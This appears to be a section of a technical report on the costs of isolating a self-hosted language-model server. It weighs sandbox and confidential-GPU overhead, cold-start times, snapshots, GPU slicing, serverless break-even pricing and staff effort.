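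gVisor's *Performance Guide* shows the same pattern. Ordinary processor instructions and memory access run at full speed, while programs that do little except handle files or network messages slow down a lot. gVisor (2023), in the post that announced its first GPU support, expected machine learning to suffer little because most data passes to and from the GPU through shared memory, without a system call each time.

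The same reasoning explains why results for confidential mode vary so widely. Asad and Grunseid found that encrypting the command channel added about 12 microseconds to every command sent to the GPU. In their vLLM test, the server sent about 185 commands per step, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5 and cut throughput by a third. With a larger batch, each step takes longer and serves more users, so the same delay matters less.

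In confidential mode, standard SGLang also made the GPU wait while it copied each finished token back to the main processor. Normally, the GPU starts on the next token during the copy. The patch moved the copying to a separate worker and cut the time per token from 8.7 to 5.6 milliseconds, about the same as without confidential mode. A company that wants confidential GPUs should therefore test its own version of its model server before buying extra capacity. For companies that don't test, Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15% to 25% more capacity.

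Older measurements overstate how much sandboxes slow a model server. In 2020, Agache and colleagues measured about 13,000 small disk reads per second inside Firecracker, although the hardware could do more than 340,000. Firecracker has since gained an optional asynchronous disk engine, and a model server rarely reads its disk after start-up. Most charts in gVisor's guide show results from an old method of intercepting system calls, which its developers no longer recommend for most uses. Even with older versions, gVisor (2021) reports that 70% of applications at the Chinese payments company Ant had less than 1% overhead after tuning, and another 25% had less than 3%.

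Stronger isolation would slow the gateway more than the model server, because the gateway handles network traffic all day. Edera's *Faster Than runc* reports processor overhead of 13% for gVisor and 4% for Kata, and disk access overhead of 12% to 16% for Kata. Edera sells a competing product, so it has a reason to publish high figures for both. But users would hardly notice even this much overhead. If the gateway spends 5 milliseconds on a request and the model takes five seconds to answer, a 13% slowdown in the gateway adds less than a millisecond.

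### What happens during a cold start

A cold start is the delay while a new instance starts and loads its model. Its five main stages are finding a machine with a free GPU, downloading the container image, starting the container or virtual machine, loading the weights, and preparing the server and GPU to answer requests.

Loading the example's 16 GB of weights takes eight seconds at 2 GB/s, and is no longer the longest stage. A bare Firecracker microVM could boot in about an eighth of a second in 2020, but that figure doesn't apply here because Firecracker can't run this GPU workload.

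Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work*, timed the startup of a model with 15.2 GB of weights, almost the same size as the example's. They used vLLM on an RTX A6000 GPU, with the software already installed. Startup took 74.3 seconds, but loading the weights took only 6.9 of them. vLLM spent 24.4 seconds compiling the model into efficient GPU code and 12.6 seconds calculating how much memory it could use for its cache. Most of the remaining time was spent starting processes and loading libraries.

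Downloading the image can take even longer. In *Dissecting LLM Container Cold-Start*, Microsoft's robcronin (2026) measured 141 seconds for a 14 GB vLLM image on a machine with nothing cached. *Shielded but Lightweight* (2026) reports that starting the container itself takes 1.0 second with runc and 6.7 seconds with Kata, on Arm processors without a GPU.

These figures come from different machines, but together they give a rough estimate for the example.

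| Stage | Ordinary container | Kata |
|---|---|---|
| Image download | 141 s | 141 s |
| Container or virtual machine start | 1 s | 7 s |
| Weight loading at 2 GB/s | 8 s | 8 s |
| Server and GPU preparation | 67 s | 67 s |
| Total | 217 s | 223 s |

The table leaves out scheduling, which is quick if a suitable GPU is free but can take minutes if the company has to rent a new machine. On this estimate, Kata increases startup time by about 3%, or about 8% if the node already has the image.

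Attaching the GPU can make the difference larger. *MQFQ-Sticky* (2025) found that NVIDIA's software added more than 1.5 seconds to the start of an ordinary GPU container. With passthrough, the host must also reserve the virtual machine's memory and map it for the GPU before the virtual machine starts. This takes longer for virtual machines with more memory (cpaelzer, *Slow VFIO guest startup*, 2024).

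Some machines have been much slower to boot. Augustin (2024), in *drivers/pci*, reported that a virtual machine with four H100 GPUs took about two minutes. A later kernel fix roughly halved the time spent setting up the GPUs. In one test in Augustin's *VM boots slowly with large-BAR GPU Passthrough due to pci/probe.c redundancy*, the time from the end of the start command to the network name lookup stage of the boot fell from 2 minutes 30 seconds to 1 minute 30 seconds. The report also links to a setting that speeds up booting much further. A virtual machine with one GPU should start faster, but the company would need to time it on its own hardware to be sure.

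Confidential mode slows the loading of weights because the processor has to encrypt them on the way to the GPU. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.5 GB/s in one test, compared with 51.6 GB/s normally. At those speeds, loading 16 GB takes 4.6 seconds instead of 0.3. The delay is negligible for a server that loads one model and runs for weeks, but it adds up when a server keeps switching models. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, found that throughput with frequent switching was 45% to 70% higher without confidential mode.

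### Caches, streaming and snapshots

ServerlessLLM, an influential system from 2024, was designed to load model weights faster. It keeps model files in each server's memory and on its local disks, and overlaps the steps of moving them to the GPU. That was a sensible goal then, but in the test by Kim and colleagues, loading the weights instantly would have saved only 6.9 of the 74.3 seconds.

Saving the compiled code helps more, cutting 27 seconds from the same model's start and taking up 34 MB. Kim and colleagues went further by letting several servers share the weights, compiled code and other start-up results, and by keeping processes waiting with the libraries already loaded. Together these changes cut the start to 16 seconds on a server that had never run the model. They emulated the shared memory on a single machine, so a real cluster may give different results.

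*Foundry* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) saves the lists of GPU commands that vLLM normally records at every start. For a model with 235 billion weights, this cut initialisation from ten minutes to 3.9 seconds.

Streaming an image lets a container start before the download finishes. In robcronin's tests, this reduced the cold start of llama.cpp, a lightweight model server, from 139 to 78 seconds. But it slowed vLLM down, and start-up alone took more than 15 minutes. The company would do better to keep the image on the node and save the compiled code. Robcronin says this brings vLLM restarts down to about 45 to 60 seconds.

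Restoring a memory snapshot skips most of the start-up. *LooseLeaf* (2026) estimates median restore times of 2.5 and 4.4 seconds for two GPU snapshot systems, including the time to start the container. The workloads were computational notebooks, so a full model server could take longer.

Restoring a snapshot of all 72 GB that vLLM reserves on the example's GPU would take 36 seconds from a 2 GB/s disk, whereas restoring only the weights would take eight. Most of the 72 GB is cache, which may contain users' conversations, so the company should take the snapshot before the server receives its first prompt and leave out the empty cache.

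Liu and colleagues point out that ordinary process snapshots save all processor and GPU state together. The server should therefore load its credentials and generate random keys only after each restore, as with serverless snapshots.

Snapshots and compiled code need the same protection as container images. Someone who can alter them can run code on every server that loads them, even if the weights are in a safe format. The company should sign them and check the signature before each use. It also has to make a new snapshot after every security update, because restoring an old one brings back the unpatched program.

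### Capacity that sits idle

Passthrough can leave GPU capacity unused, as *Analyzing GPU Performance in Virtualized Environments* (2026) notes. Suppose the example company also runs a small search model. Both models could share one GPU in ordinary containers, but each would need its own GPU in separate virtual machines with passthrough.

Renting an A100 machine cost $3 to $4 an hour in April 2026, according to Microsoft's robcronin. At $3.50 an hour, the second GPU would cost $2,520 for a 30-day month, while losing 4% of the first GPU's throughput would cost about $100. The company could avoid most of the extra rent by using MIG or virtual GPUs, if its isolation software supports them.

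Peng and colleagues compared the total cost of Pegatron's coding model with that of a commercial API. The model cost 40.1% less than the API when the project paid only for its share of the GPUs, but 43.8% more when the project had to reserve them for itself. Reserving the GPUs therefore made the same work about 2.4 times as expensive. The study followed one developer on one project, so the ratio will differ elsewhere, but few of the speed penalties above are nearly as large.

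Slices reduce this waste but don't eliminate it. NVIDIA reports that half a GPU delivered 77% of the throughput of a whole one. At that rate, two halves would do 54% more work than the whole, so the test probably left some of the whole GPU idle. The example's model would do worse on a slice when prompts are long. A half-GPU slice at $1.75 an hour can hold four long requests at once, which costs 44 cents an hour per request, compared with 29 cents on the whole GPU, which can hold 12.

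### Always-on, sliced or serverless

A serverless GPU avoids paying for idle capacity, but usually at a higher hourly price. The break-even point is

break-even hours per day = 24 × hourly price of the always-on GPU ÷ hourly price of the serverless GPU.

Serverless is cheaper if the provider bills for fewer hours than this. Serverless prices vary by provider and may not include the processor and memory, so the table shows several possible totals. It assumes that a whole GPU costs $3.50 an hour and that, when the company uses a half-GPU slice, the other half is charged to another workload.

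| Serverless price per hour | Break-even with a whole GPU | Break-even with a half-GPU slice |
|---|---|---|
| $3.50 | 24 hours a day | 12 hours a day |
| $5.25 | 16 hours a day | 8 hours a day |
| $7.00 | 12 hours a day | 6 hours a day |
| $10.50 | 8 hours a day | 4 hours a day |

At $7 an hour, a serverless GPU that runs for two hours a day costs $14 a day, while the slice costs $42 and the whole GPU costs $84. At 20 hours a day, serverless costs $140 and the other two cost the same. The slice is then the cheapest option if it can handle the traffic. If it can't, the whole GPU is the cheapest.

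The formula uses the hours the provider bills, which can be much longer than the time the model spends answering. Suppose 30 employees each use the assistant for two minutes, spread evenly over the day, for a total of one hour of work. If every visit needs a 90-second start, and the instance then waits 15 minutes before it shuts down, the company could pay for 9.25 hours. At $7 an hour, that is about $65, more than the slice costs. Every employee would also wait 90 seconds for the first answer. If the same hour of work came in one block, the company would pay for less than 1.3 hours, or about $9.

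Serverless therefore suits work that arrives in a few bursts, such as a nightly batch of documents. For an assistant that people use now and then throughout the day, a slice is likely to be cheaper and faster. Keeping one serverless instance running all the time would remove the wait, but at these prices it would cost twice as much as renting the GPU directly.

### Engineers' time

Staff effort has the weakest evidence of the four costs, because nobody seems to have measured how long teams spend running each kind of sandbox. Supporters of Kata say running it takes little work. Superuser describes a setup in which teams keep their existing images and only select a different runtime.

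Stronger isolation also makes more work for the platform team. One version of NVIDIA's *GPU Operator with Kata Containers* supports only new installations, so a company with an existing cluster would have to build another. It also allows only one GPU per container. With gVisor, the team has to keep the GPU driver on a version that gVisor supports. Even plain MIG takes some planning, because Malleni and colleagues note that changing fixed slices can interrupt running services.

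For a small deployment, this staff time probably matters more than speed. If an engineer costs $100 an hour, one extra day of work a month costs $800, eight times as much as a 4% loss of throughput on the example's single GPU. The same 4% loss would cost a company with 100 GPUs about $10,000 a month, while the extra staff time might grow only slightly. Large operators therefore have good reason to tune their sandboxes. A small company has more to gain from a managed sandbox, or from a simpler setup that it can keep patched.
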